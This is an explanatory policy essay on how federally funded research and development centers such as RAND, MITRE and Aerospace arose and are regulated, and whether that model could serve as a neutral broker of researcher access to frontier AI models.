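# Federally funded research and development centers as a model for neutral brokers of access to AI models

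## What is a federally funded research and development center, and what would an AI access broker do?

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC, or simply "center") is a research organization that a private body runs for a US government agency under a long-term contract. Examples include Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory; the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds space probes for NASA; and much smaller groups that study how the Army recruits soldiers or how to regulate nuclear waste. Their staff are not civil servants, but they see government secrets and supplier data (confidential information that companies hand over when selling to the government) that ordinary contractors do not. In return, the centers may not compete for ordinary federal contracts and must be free of outside interests that could slant their advice.

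That bargain could also be useful in artificial intelligence. A few companies, the developers, build the most capable AI models and control who may study them. Outside researchers who want more access than ordinary customers have must ask the developer of the model they want to study. A neutral access broker could stand between the two, decide who gets to study a model and on what terms, and provide the means to do it. The broker would need the trust of rival companies and would hold their secrets. Centers have worked under similar conditions for decades, and the Federation of American Scientists has already proposed a new one for AI in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, though its mission would be wider than brokering access.

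### The center and its operator

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the US government's purchasing rules, defines these centers. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that a center exists to meet a special long-term research need that neither the agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as well. The agency that funds and oversees the center is its sponsor. A written sponsoring agreement sets the center's mission and limits. It lasts at most five years, but the sponsor may renew it after a review. Renewals can continue for decades, and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has worked under the same contract since 1964. Because a contractor employs the staff, many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply, which was one of the model's original attractions.

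The contractor that runs a center is its operator, and the two are easy to confuse. MITRE and RAND, both nonprofits, are strictly speaking operators, though people usually name them as examples of FFRDCs. Each runs several centers and does other work. A center may be a free-standing organization or, in the words of the regulation that MITRE's *FFRDCs* quotes, an "identifiably separate operating unit" of its parent. It can also continue under a new operator. RAND ran the Science and Technology Policy Institute, which advises the White House on science, until December 2003, when the Institute for Defense Analyses took it over.

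The table below lists the ten centers that MITRE and RAND operate, drawn from MITRE's *R&D Centers* and RAND's equivalent page. It also gives each center's type and its federally funded research and development spending in fiscal 2025. The Department of Defense, which sponsors four of the ten, now also uses the title Department of War.

| Operator | Center | Sponsor | Type | Federal R&D spending, fiscal 2025 |
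|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE | National Security Engineering Center | Department of Defense | Systems engineering and integration | $1,494 million |
| MITRE | Center for Enterprise Modernization | Treasury and its Internal Revenue Service, with three co-sponsors | Systems engineering and integration | $202 million |
| MITRE | Health FFRDC (officially the CMS Alliance to Modernize Healthcare) | Department of Health and Human Services | Study and analysis | $188 million |
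| MITRE | Center for Advanced Aviation System Development | Federal Aviation Administration | Research laboratory | $178 million |
| MITRE | Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute | Department of Homeland Security | Systems engineering and integration | $162 million |
| MITRE | National Cybersecurity FFRDC (officially the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence) | National Institute of Standards and Technology | Systems engineering and integration | $30 million |
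| RAND | National Defense Research Institute | Department of Defense | Study and analysis | $79 million |
| RAND | Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center | Department of Homeland Security | Study and analysis | $57 million |
| RAND | Project AIR FORCE | Department of the Air Force | Study and analysis | $55 million |
| RAND | Arroyo Center | Department of the Army | Study and analysis | $46 million |

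RAND's four centers add up to about $236 million. RAND's *How We're Funded* puts the organization's total revenue in the same year at $469.7 million, so about half of RAND's work happens outside its centers, though this is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different accounts. The revenue from outside the centers includes $72.6 million from the federal health department and related agencies, for which RAND runs no center, and money from foundations, private donors, foreign governments and companies. Companies supply only $2.9 million, but they include Microsoft's Dutch arm and the drug maker Genentech.

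The restrictions apply to the center itself, which matters for any claim about independence. Gallo points out that the ban on competing with private firms for federal research contracts does not cover the parent organization or its other subsidiaries. An operator also does not have to be a nonprofit. A subsidiary of Honeywell, the industrial company, runs Sandia National Laboratories, and Leidos Biomedical Research runs the government's cancer laboratory at Frederick, Maryland. The Defense Department is stricter than the regulation and accepts only nonprofits as operators of its own centers.

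### Types, numbers and money

Centers fall into three types, under a classification that the Defense Department devised and the National Science Foundation (NSF) adopted. Research and development laboratories invent and prototype technology. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA, is typical. Study and analysis centers advise on policy and strategy, mostly through reports. RAND's Arroyo Center does this for the Army, on subjects ranging from force design to personnel retention. Systems engineering and integration centers help an agency decide what to buy and check that the parts work together. The Aerospace Corporation's center does this for the Air Force, on space systems that other companies build.

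Of the three, the engineering center has the most delicate position. Its engineers work for the buyer, examine the sellers' designs, and advise on which are good enough. They usually cannot do this without seeing companies' confidential files, whereas a study center can often write a useful report without them.

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, NSF's statistical office, keeps the official register. Its *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026) has 41 entries as of February 2026. NSF adds a center when the head of an agency reports having approved it, and does not itself judge whether the center qualifies. By Gallo's count, 26 of the 41 are laboratories, 10 are study and analysis centers and 5 do systems engineering and integration. The Department of Energy sponsors 16 and the Defense Department 10. The number of centers peaked at 74 in 1969,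 and some of those that have since left the list gave up the status so that they could compete with industry. The figure of 42, which still circulates, was right in 2021 but went out of date in October 2024, when a radio observatory at Green Bank, West Virginia, merged back into a larger center.

The centers spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal 2025, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025* (2026). The federal government paid $31.3 billion of that, or 98.4%, and businesses paid $257 million. Five years earlier, the federal government paid $23.1 billion. Part of the rise is inflation, and nearly $1 billion of it appeared in the year the Idaho National Laboratory began to classify more of its work as research.

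Very little federal funding for FFRDCs goes to the kind of organization that an access broker would resemble. When the survey's figures are added up by type, the laboratories receive about 87% of the federal money, the five engineering centers about 10%, and the ten study centers under 3%. The ten MITRE and RAND centers together receive roughly 8%. Funding totals for FFRDCs therefore mostly reflect nuclear, energy and space laboratories, and the budget of Los Alamos is a poor guide to what a broker would cost.

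### Organizational conflicts of interest

A company can give the government bad advice without anyone in it being dishonest, simply because one answer would benefit its other business. US procurement law treats this as an organizational conflict of interest, in which an organization's other business or ties could bias its work or give it an unfair advantage. The law firm Steptoe traces the usual division into three kinds to a 1995 decision by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog that also rules on complaints from losing bidders. For years the Federal Acquisition Regulation implied these categories without naming them. In January 2025 three agencies proposed adding definitions, in the Federal Register notice *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), but a later update to the regulation left them out, according to *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, by the law firm Fox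 Rothschild. The proposed wording is still the clearest official statement of what the three kinds mean.

*Unequal access to information* arises when a bidder has nonpublic information that its rivals lack. A consultant might read several aircraft makers' cost data while advising the Air Force on prices, and then bid against those same companies.

*Biased ground rules* arise when a contractor's work on one job helps shape the competition for another. For example, an engineering firm might write a radar specification that only its sister company can meet.

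*Impaired objectivity* is the broadest of the three. It covers any contractor with an interest in giving biased advice or, as a George Washington University guide puts it, an economic incentive to do so. A firm might test security software for an agency while its subsidiary sells one of the products under test. The 2025 proposal also considered a regulator that hires consultants whose employees also work for a company the agency regulates. The same could happen in AI, where few people understand frontier models and many of them have worked for a developer.

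A ban on competing works better against unequal access and biased ground rules than against impaired objectivity. The first two cause harm when the contractor or an affiliate later bids for work. An organization that can never bid has little use for a rival's prices or a rigged specification, provided that its affiliates cannot use them either. Impaired objectivity can arise without a later bid, from a client, an investment or a large gift. On its face, the proposed definition is wide enough to cover a contractor that tells an agency what it wants to hear in the hope of a renewed contract, but the examples the agencies had in mind concerned a contractor's ties to other entities. Conflict-of-interest law was not designed mainly to address an adviser's dependence on the agency it advises.

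When an ordinary contractor has a conflict of interest, officials can redesign the job to avoid it, bar the firm from certain later contracts, or accept a mitigation plan, such as a firewall that keeps information from moving between parts of the company. Under the 2025 proposal, they could also have accepted a risk to objectivity that they judged to be low and worth taking. A center, by contrast, must be free of such conflicts altogether, at least on paper.

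### What an access broker would do

The broker would begin by vetting applicants. It has to establish who an applicant is, whether the project is sound, whether it needs the depth of access requested, and who else is paying. A scientist who consults for one developer and asks to look inside a competitor's model, for example, has a conflict of interest arising from unequal access to information. The broker also has to consider misuse, because some of what safety researchers ask for would be equally useful to someone who wanted to strip a model of its safeguards. Vetting is also a way to ration limited computing power and staff time, so the broker will turn away some good projects.

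The broker would next have to settle terms with the developers. These include which models are on offer, whether any are unreleased, and who pays for the computing. They also include whether the company may watch what researchers type, and whether it will promise not to suspend or sue someone whose tests break its ordinary terms of use. A lone academic has little leverage over these terms. A broker negotiating for hundreds of researchers has more, but perhaps not much, because a developer can decline. Even the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, works through voluntary agreements with the companies, according to NIST, the standards institute that houses it. An aircraft maker opens its books to the Air Force because it wants to sell aircraft, but a developer has no comparable reason to open a model to its critics. A broker without legal powers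 would therefore have to keep the companies willing to cooperate.

The broker then has to supply the access itself, which can take several forms. With ordinary queries, the most limited form, the researcher sends text and reads the reply as a customer would, perhaps with higher usage limits or with some safety filters switched off. Fine-tuning goes further by letting the researcher continue the model's training on new examples, for instance to find out how little data it takes to undo the safety training. Some projects need the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between receiving a question and giving an answer, which offer a view of how it reaches that answer. The deepest access is to the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer, alter it and pass it on, so a broker would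 probably keep them on guarded machines, let researchers send programs in, and check what comes out. NSF is setting up a public counterpart to parts of this job, an operations center for its National AI Research Resource, to coordinate the organizations that provide computing, data, models and tools to researchers.

In all of this work, the broker would have to protect each party's secrets from the other parties and from thieves. The developers' secrets are the most obvious, but researchers also have unpublished ideas that a company could copy, or test questions that would be useless once the company had trained a model on them. The government may contribute classified material, for example to test whether a model helps with building weapons.

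The broker's last task, and probably the most disputed, is to decide what may be published. Developers will want to read papers before publication so they can remove trade secrets and fix any weaknesses before attackers learn of them. These requests are reasonable, but developers could also use them to delay embarrassing results. Officials may also want to hold a paper back, sometimes for good reasons. A broker would need firm deadlines for objections and someone with the authority to overrule them, or a party could block a paper simply by continuing to object.

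### Neutral between whom?

At every one of these steps the broker could lean toward one of three parties: the developers, the government or the researchers.

A neutral broker must not favor one AI company over its rivals, whether by leaking what it learns or by examining some models more harshly than others. It must also not favor the companies as a group over the people who study them. This second kind of bias is the more likely of the two if the broker depends on the companies' goodwill for access or on their money for its budget.

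The government would be the natural funder of a broker modeled on an FFRDC, and funding the broker would give it many ways to influence the broker's work. It could steer access toward its own priorities, ask for results before anyone else sees them, or let a project lapse if the findings reflect badly on a minister's favored policy or a company that the administration likes. None of this would require an improper order, because the people who run the broker would know when their agreement comes up for renewal and would have reason to keep the government satisfied.

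Researchers are the easiest party to overlook. They compete with each other for access, and a broker could come to favor famous universities, familiar names or people whose conclusions cause no trouble. It could also favor itself. Centers employ their own researchers, and if a broker did the same, its staff would compete with the applicants whose proposals they read.

Two of these parties have rough counterparts at existing centers. The developers correspond to companies that sell to the government, and the sponsor is the government in both cases. The definition of a center does not mention outside researchers who apply for a share of a scarce resource, though some centers do serve them. Which of these kinds of neutrality do the FFRDC rules protect?

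## Why did the government forbid these centers to compete with industry?

The FFRDC rules grew out of disputes between the Air Force and its suppliers in the 1940s and 1950s. The Air Force wanted expert advice on weapons that its own officers could not specify or supervise. An adviser needed to see every manufacturer's plans to do this well, but manufacturers objected to showing their plans to a company that might bid against them. The Air Force tried several other arrangements before it settled on advisers that had no products to sell.

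### RAND leaves Douglas Aircraft

At the end of the Second World War, General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, wanted to keep some of the wartime scientists working on military problems. Air Force planners doubted that they could recruit good people on civil service pay or under direct military command, and they did not expect a university to want a highly secret project. They decided to start inside an existing company, and in March 1946 they gave Douglas Aircraft a $10 million contract, called Project RAND (short for research and development), to study intercontinental warfare and recommend weapons for it. Personal ties helped, as Arnold's son had married Donald Douglas's daughter, according to *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (1995), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

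The Air Force expected the whole industry to take part in Project RAND, which gave subcontracts to Boeing and Northrop. These companies were helping a group employed by Douglas, their competitor, to advise the Air Force on what to buy, and people in the industry soon complained of a conflict of interest. Douglas's managers were also unhappy, because they believed the Air Force had withheld contracts that the company would otherwise have won, in order to appear impartial.

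In 1948 RAND became an independent nonprofit corporation with start-up money from the Ford Foundation, and that November it took over the Air Force contract. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that by then many people in industry and the Defense Department felt strongly that no major company should own such a group.

By 1952 Air Force officials were complaining that RAND took its neutrality too far, refusing to join any analysis that could lead to a contract for a particular firm. Unlike a study group, engineers who supervised the building of a missile could not avoid such analysis.

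### The Ramo-Wooldridge hardware ban

In February 1954 an Air Force committee concluded that the United States could develop an intercontinental missile by 1960. The Air Force wanted an independent organization to design the missile as a whole, set the requirements for each part and check the work of the companies that built them. It hired the Ramo-Wooldridge Corporation, a young firm led by the engineers Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge, and gave it access to government plans and other contractors' confidential data. In return, General Bernard Schriever, who ran the missile program, barred the firm from making hardware for any program on which it gave technical direction.

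Aircraft companies objected from the start, according to *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation* (Johnson, 2002), an official Air Force history. They thought one of the manufacturers should integrate each weapon, as was the Air Force's usual practice, and feared that Schriever was creating a powerful competitor with inside knowledge of Air Force plans. Ramo-Wooldridge separated its missile staff, who became the Space Technology Laboratories, and set up its headquarters at a separate site. The other companies kept complaining and withheld information from the firm wherever they could. This was a practical problem as well as a political one, because the firm could not direct work that its suppliers hid from it.

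The ban also conflicted with the firm's ambitions. Ramo and Wooldridge did not believe that their company could grow without manufacturing, so they pursued production work in computers, semiconductors and aircraft parts, which the ban did not cover. The Air Force began to relax the ban after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, letting the firm build missile hardware to test nose cones that General Electric had made. That work led the firm, which inspected its competitors' designs, to bid on building a lunar probe. The launcher carrying the first probe exploded in August 1958, but in October NASA launched Pioneer 1, a second spacecraft built by the Space Technology Laboratories.

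Much of the cash for this expansion came from Thompson Products, a maker of aircraft and car parts that had backed Ramo-Wooldridge from the beginning and now took stock in return. The two companies merged on October 31, 1958, and became TRW. The hardware ban in Ramo-Wooldridge's contract did not cover Thompson Products, so the engineers who read the missile makers' files had a parent company that was free to sell hardware.

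TRW tried to solve this by making the Space Technology Laboratories a subsidiary with a separate board. It kept its own directors and senior managers off that board and recruited the war hero Jimmy Doolittle to chair it. The Office of Technology Assessment calls the result only a "potential seeming conflict of interest" and compares it to Douglas's ownership of RAND. But suppliers had already held back information on suspicion alone.

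Representative Chet Holifield of California chaired hearings on the arrangement in February and March 1959. Critics attacked the laboratories' "intimate and privileged position" with the Air Force, while Schriever defended it, as did Ramo and other TRW executives. The secretary of the Air Force vetoed a proposal to sell the laboratories to public investors because any private owner would still run them for profit. Holifield's subcommittee agreed, and in September it recommended turning the laboratories into a nonprofit institution like RAND. On this view, separate offices and boards were not enough as long as the laboratories' owners could gain from what the laboratories knew.

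Schriever resisted, fearing that the best engineers would leave. A second committee, under Clark Millikan of the California Institute of Technology, also favored a nonprofit. It listed the functions to move: advanced planning, initial system design, the evaluation of contractors' proposals and the monitoring of their work. TRW did not want to give up the laboratories, so the Air Force asked a group of private citizens to found a new organization, the Aerospace Corporation, which was established in June 1960. It began with a board, a contract and a $5 million advance, but no staff. Within six months it had more than 1,700 people, three-quarters of them from the Space Technology Laboratories. To sell missiles or spacecraft to the Air Force, manufacturers now had to accept contract clauses that gave Aerospace a right of access to their plants, employees and information.

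The separation was incomplete because Schriever insisted that the Space Technology Laboratories keep directing the ballistic missile programs. Only the other work, including the growing space programs, moved to Aerospace. Johnson notes that TRW became the powerful competitor the industry had feared. Aerospace could keep TRW from learning more about its rivals' space projects, but TRW's engineers still knew what they had learned before the split.

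The Air Force had a similar but smaller problem in 1957. One of its offices relied on analysts at Corvey Engineering to help judge whether new weapons were feasible. Then Melpar, which sold test equipment to the Defense Department, bought Corvey. Melpar moved the analysts into a separate organization with its own quarters, but industry and the Air Force's research command objected. In 1958 RAND helped set up a nonprofit called Analytic Services, or ANSER, to take over the work.

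### MITRE and the companies that would not bid

MITRE grew out of an air defense project, not a scandal. In the early 1950s the Lincoln Laboratory, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran for the military, designed the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), a network of radars and computers for directing the defense of North America against bombers. By the mid-1950s someone had to make a growing number of fighters and missiles from many contractors work with SAGE. The Air Force offered Lincoln the job in May 1956. Lincoln declined in September because its managers preferred research to development and did not want the closer Air Force control that the work would bring.

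The Air Force then asked thirteen companies for proposals, but only RCA submitted one. The winner would gain inside knowledge and therefore be unable to bid for production contracts, which Johnson reports put other companies off. Air Force headquarters rejected RCA anyway. Its reasons are unclear, but Johnson thinks the trouble over Ramo-Wooldridge had probably made Air Force leaders wary of another profit-making adviser. The nonprofit System Development Corporation, a RAND offshoot that wrote programs for SAGE, wanted the work, but the Air Force did not think it was qualified.

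In January 1958, the secretary of the Air Force and MIT's acting president agreed to solve the problem by splitting off the division of Lincoln Laboratory that had already been doing much of the integration. That division became the core of the MITRE Corporation, which formed that July with no shareholders and a charter that limited it to government work.

A ban strict enough to reassure rivals also drove away most of the companies able to do the work, because the money was in production contracts and few companies would give them up for an engineering job. That left the Air Force with an organization that had never intended to manufacture anything. MITRE still says the heart of the concept is that centers "neither market nor manufacture" what the government buys.

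### A second complaint from industry

The argument continued after the nonprofits were set up. Companies no longer had to worry that the Air Force's adviser would build rockets, but they were now losing engineering work to tax-exempt organizations that the government had created and kept supplied with contracts. A statement in the *Congressional Record* of June 1960 described the centers as nationalized industry, subsidized and untaxed, that competed with private business. The Office of Technology Assessment concedes that "it is not entirely possible to refute this criticism". At a 1961 House hearing on Aerospace, critics also complained about hiring, calling such organizations "piratic employers" of scarce scientists.

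The ban on competing came to have two justifications. One concerns information, since a center that has read a company's files should not bid against that company. The other concerns subsidy, and it would apply even to a center that had never seen a confidential document. For example, a center that helps a state government plan its roads uses no aerospace company's secrets, but a private consultant could still complain of unfair competition.

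### Putting the rules in writing

Each of these arrangements rested on its own contract and charter. The first broad review came from a committee that President Kennedy appointed in 1961 under his budget director, David Bell. Its April 1962 report, known as the Bell Report, covered all federal contracting for research and discussed the centers only briefly. The committee worried mainly that the government was losing the ability to judge the advice it bought. According to a history quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Government in-house talent and the Bell Report of 1962* (2021), the committee wanted agencies to have enough in-house expertise to keep contractors' technical advice from becoming the decision itself. It recommended higher federal salaries to help agencies hire and keep good scientists.

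The committee concluded that nonprofits, "if strongly led", could be independent of both the government and the market, and so useful as a source of objective advice. It did not want to end the use of contractors. Its view was friendlier than that in Congress, where the House Appropriations Committee had written in 1961 that contracts with nonprofits were to a considerable extent "merely a subterfuge" for avoiding civil service pay scales. The committee also thought that the government should have first claim on the assets of any organization it had paid to set up. The early charters differed on this point. RAND's assets would have gone to charitable purposes that the Ford Foundation chose, and Aerospace's to the government.

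The next document defined what counted as a center. In 1962 there were 66 of them, loosely called Federal Contract Research Centers. In November 1967 the chairman of the Federal Council for Science and Technology, a committee of government agencies, renamed them federally funded research and development centers and set criteria for a master list. As Gallo summarizes the criteria, a center had to do or manage research under the government's direction, be a separate organization or unit, and have a relationship of five years or more with its agency. It also had to be government-owned, have a budget of at least $500,000 a year, and receive at least 70% of its funding from one agency. The 70% test distinguished centers that depended on one agency from ordinary contractors with many customers.

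These criteria described the existing centers more than they regulated them, and they did not fit every center. A 1982 comparison found that Aerospace and the centers at MITRE and RAND were not government-owned facilities. Gallo's list of the 1967 criteria contains no ban on competing and no rule about conflicts of interest, even though the need for such rules was the central lesson of RAND's split from Douglas 19 years earlier.

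Meanwhile, the operators were taking on nondefense work, partly because Congress had capped their defense funding and the Defense Department had encouraged them to diversify. By 1975 this work took up 46% of professional hours at RAND and 37% at MITRE, and critics accused the centers of poaching work from industry. Under a 1976 Defense Department plan, RAND and MITRE separated their centers from the rest of their business. RAND put its Air Force research into a distinct unit, Project AIR FORCE, and MITRE did the same with its military command and communications work. The distinction between a center and its operator, which is important in the present rules, owes much to this reorganization.

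The Office of Federal Procurement Policy, the part of the White House budget office that oversees purchasing, issued the government-wide ban in April 1984 in Policy Letter 84-1. By then 34 centers were receiving more than $4 billion a year from five agencies, and the government had no comprehensive policy on what they could do. A federal procurement commission had recommended in 1972 that the government keep the option of using centers, but that agency heads regularly review whether each was still needed. The letter, reprinted in the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Federally Funded Research & Development Centers* (1995), adopted both recommendations and set the five-year limit on sponsoring agreements.

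The letter also turned the old Air Force bargain, special access in exchange for a ban on competing, into a general rule, which already exempted parent organizations. It loosened the 1967 funding test by requiring 70% of funding to come from the government as a whole, with one agency "usually predominating".

At about the same time, Congress strengthened the case for the ban by passing the Competition in Contracting Act, which made open bidding the norm for federal purchases but let agencies fund their centers without it. A center that did not have to compete for its main contract would have had an advantage over companies that did.

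The government moved the rules from a policy letter into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which contracting officers work from, on February 5, 1990, according to the date the Code of Federal Regulations gives for the FFRDC section. Most of the content stayed the same, but the drafters made the purpose more explicit by writing that the government does not intend a center to "use its privileged information or access to facilities to compete with the private sector". They also expanded the review that comes before each renewal. In 1984 sponsors had to assess how efficiently and effectively a center met their needs, and from 1990 they also had to assess whether it could maintain its objectivity and independence.

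### Whose interests the rules protect

Contractors got the most specific protection. They had complained the loudest, and they could do real damage by withholding their data. The government got advisers with no product to sell, but it could still influence them itself. The founders of the early centers considered that danger, and the Air Force put RAND in California partly so that routine requests from Washington would not interrupt its research. But the 1984 letter is much more precise about competition with industry than about pressure from the sponsor.

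Outside researchers barely appear in this history. Universities, mostly in the Southeast, formed an association in 1946 to take part in atomic research at Oak Ridge, but that arrangement was unrelated to the ban on competing. The 1984 letter required a center's governing documents to cover four subjects: its mission, how its relationship with its sponsor would end, the ban on competing, and whether it could work for anyone else. The letter did not require them to cover fair access to the center's facilities or publication, even though agencies had until then decided case by case whether outsiders could see a center's studies. A center could take people outside the government as customers if its sponsor agreed, but a scientist it turned away had no grounds for complaint under the letter.

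## What do the rules require today?

The government's rules for centers fill only a few pages of Part 35 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which covers research contracts. Most provisions bind the sponsor, and only a handful bind the center. Since 2025 the rules have existed in two versions, an old one that remains in the Code of Federal Regulations and a new one that agencies follow in practice.

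### The 2025 rewrite

Executive Order 14275, issued in 2025, called for a purchasing regulation that contains only what statute requires or sound procurement needs. On July 24, 2025, the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council (FAR Council), which writes the regulation, released a new Part 35. The council wanted to remove outdated barriers and make government research more attractive to innovative commercial firms, according to the law firm Schwabe's summary, *Federal Acquisition Regulations Revised for R&D and Construction*. The rewrite cut a lot of general guidance on research contracts but kept most of the material on centers, moving it from section 35.017 to a new subpart, 35.4.

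At this stage, the council posted the new text online as a model without changing the regulation. Agencies had 30 days to adopt it through class deviations, orders that let an agency depart from the regulation for a whole category of contracts. The National Law Review notes that the council did not publish the model text in the Federal Register. The Defense Department's version did not take effect until February 1, 2026.

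Formal rulemaking on Part 35 began on September 18, 2026, when the council proposed a combined rule for Parts 16, 17 and 35 and gave the public until October 19 to comment. *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that the proposal set no date for a final rule but takes the short comment period as a sign that the council intends to move quickly. Until a final rule takes effect, section 35.017 remains the codified law, but the agencies' deviations override it. The final wording could differ from the 2025 text, since the council's proposals for some other parts of the regulation go further than its 2025 model text.

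### Special access and the duties that come with it

Under *FAR Overhaul* (2025), the official text of the new Part 35, a center has "special access" to government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary information, and to government employees, facilities and equipment. The older section, *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, described this as access beyond what is common in "the normal contractual relationship". Neither version requires a company to show a center its files. That obligation has to come from somewhere else, such as the contract clauses that gave the Aerospace Corporation a right to enter manufacturers' plants.

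In return, the center must conduct its business in a way that suits its special relationship with the government, operate in the public interest "with objectivity and independence", be free of organizational conflicts of interest, and fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor. The rewrite split these duties from one long sentence into a numbered list without changing their substance.

The regulation does not specify whom the center should be independent of. It encourages long-term relationships between centers and the government, which should, among other things, help a center stay objective and independent, understand its sponsor's needs, and respond quickly. The drafters evidently thought that closeness to the sponsor would support independence. This makes some sense, because an adviser with secure funding does not have to please whoever might offer the next contract. But the sponsor provides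 that security, and the regulation has no separate safeguard for a center whose findings the sponsor dislikes.

The duty to be free of conflicts is worded as absolute, but the subpart does not define a conflict. A sponsor has to look for a definition in the general rules on contractors' conflicts, which are unsettled.

Centers must disclose information to their sponsors, but no clause requires them to publish their findings, client lists or sponsoring agreements. Sponsors must give the National Science Foundation the information it requests to maintain its list of centers, including the agreements, but the regulation does not require the foundation to publish what it receives. Under a separate provision on research contracts in general, agencies "should" share results with the private sector, subject to the rules on security and data protection, but the decision is left to the agency.

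The sponsor may not see everything either, because the conditions for creating a center require disclosure of the center's affairs "as an FFRDC". An operator with a large outside business could read this as excluding its other clients and investments, where some of the conflicts that could bias a center would arise. A careful sponsor would ask for broader disclosure in the agreement, which the regulation allows.

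### Two bans on competing

The regulation restricts competition by centers in two places. Under the policy statement, centers "must not" use their special access to information or facilities to compete with private firms. This applies in any market, but only when a center uses that access. Sponsoring agreements must also prohibit a center from competing with other organizations for federal contracts, except contracts to operate a center. This second ban applies even if the center's access gives it no advantage.

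In the earlier example, a center helps a state government plan its roads. The center is not seeking a federal contract, so the blunter ban does not apply, and it violates the policy statement only if it uses privileged information or facilities. A private consultant who wanted the job would probably have no case under either provision. The rules therefore protect less against subsidized competition, one of the two historical reasons for the ban, than against the misuse of privileged information.

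The wording "must not" is new. The old section said only that it was "not the Government's intent" for a center to compete in this way, and a center could have argued that a statement of intent created no duty. Even so, centers were never free to bid, because the old rules already required an explicit ban in every sponsoring agreement or in the sponsor's own policies.

Schwabe's *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting* (2025), a line-by-line comparison of the old and new texts, shows two less conspicuous changes that may be more important. The old ban covered responses to a federal "request for proposal", which is only one of the ways agencies invite offers. The new ban covers competition for federal contracts generally, so a center can no longer argue that a competition falls outside the ban because the agency used a different procedure. A center may still answer an agency's requests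 for information about what the center can do, unless its sponsor objects.

The rewrite tightened the rule for centers, but it also loosened the rule for the parent organizations that operate them. Under the old text, the ban was "not required to be applied" to a center's parent or the parent's other subsidiaries in their work outside the center, so a sponsor could choose whether to restrict them. Under the new text, the restriction "does not apply" to them. Sponsors can still add terms to an agreement, presumably including a limit on the parent, but the parent would have a better argument for refusing because the regulation now excludes that work from the ban.

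The exemption matters only when a center has a parent organization, such as RAND or MITRE, because it determines how much of that organization the ban covers. The regulation requires such a center to be a separate unit of its parent but does not specify how separate. It does not require a firewall between the two, separate staff, or a waiting period before an engineer who has read suppliers' files at the center can work on a bid at the parent. The ban on exploiting privileged access also names only the center. If an engineer at the center passed a supplier's prices to a sister company, the center would surely have broken its duties, but the subpart does not directly prohibit the sister company from using them.

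### Work for other customers

A nonsponsor is any organization, "in or outside of the Federal Government", that pays for specific work at a center without being party to its sponsoring agreement. The agreement must state whether the center may accept work from nonsponsors. If it may, the agreement must set out the procedure and any limits on which nonsponsors are eligible.

Companies can be among those customers. The old text explicitly listed "profit organizations" as possible nonsponsors, along with other federal agencies, state and local governments and nonprofits. The 2025 text drops "profit organizations" and keeps the other examples. It also changes whom a center may work for when the private sector cannot supply what the customer needs, from "other than the sponsoring agency" to "agencies other than its sponsor."

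The more natural reading of these edits is that each sponsor decides in the agreement whether its center may work for companies, though they could also be read as a ban on such work. The definition of a nonsponsor did not change and still covers organizations outside the government. The remaining examples also include nonprofits, which are not agencies, so the permission for agencies cannot be a complete list. Businesses already pay for a small part of the centers' research, so a ban would have disrupted existing work, and the council would probably have announced it.

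On this reading, the rewrite has the odd side effect of narrowing the requirement that the work be unavailable from the private sector. The requirement used to cover work for every outside customer, and now it covers only work for agencies. A center that tests a product for a manufacturer would have to satisfy its sponsoring agreement, but the regulation would no longer bar the test if a commercial laboratory could do it.

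When another federal agency wants to use a center, it must give the sponsor documentation about competition with domestic private industry and prepare any findings required by the Economy Act, which lets one agency order work through another. If the sponsor permits it, the agency can contract directly with the center, and is then responsible for following the government's rules on open competition. The old text made the sponsor responsible for checking that a nonsponsor's work fit the center's mission, but the new text drops that sentence. All work must still "align with" the center's purpose, mission, general scope or special competency, but the clause does not specify who must ensure this.

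### Creating, renewing and closing a center

An agency that wants a new center must first verify that existing sources cannot meet its need effectively. Unless a law requires the center, the agency must publish a notice inviting comments at least 90 days before it issues the contract. It must also notify the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, set up controls to keep costs reasonable, and get approval from the head of the agency. An agency must follow the same steps to change the basic purpose of a center it already sponsors.

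Some of the tests go back to the disputes of the 1950s and 1960s. The government must have enough in-house expertise to evaluate the center's work objectively, which was the Bell Report's main concern. The center may not do "quantity production or manufacturing" unless legislation authorizes it, a rule that grew out of General Schriever's hardware ban. Because the rule bars only "quantity" production, the laboratories can build prototypes, and routinely do. The sponsor must also define the center's mission clearly enough to distinguish the center's work from work that should go to other organizations. This test protects ordinary contractors most directly, because a vague mission would let a sponsor give a center almost any work.

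A statute also requires the military departments, Homeland Security and NASA to report a new center's purpose to Congress and then wait 60 days before spending defense appropriations on it. The rule covers any center that did not exist before June 2, 1986.

The sponsoring agreement then governs the relationship. Besides the ban on competing and the rules for nonsponsor work, it must state the center's purpose and provide for an orderly end to the relationship, including who owns the buildings and equipment. It must also identify any retained earnings and include a plan for using them. The agency can instead put these terms in its general policies, so the agreement alone may not show everything that binds a center.

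Before extending an agreement for up to five more years, the sponsor must conduct a comprehensive review, and the head of the agency must decide whether to continue on the basis of what the review finds. The review has to examine:

- whether the sponsor still has the needs that the center serves, and at what level;
- whether other sources could meet them;
- how efficiently and effectively the center meets them, including whether it can stay objective, independent, quick to respond and familiar with the sponsor's needs;
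- whether its managers keep it cost-effective;
- whether it still satisfies the conditions for creating a center, and whether its agreement complies with the regulation.

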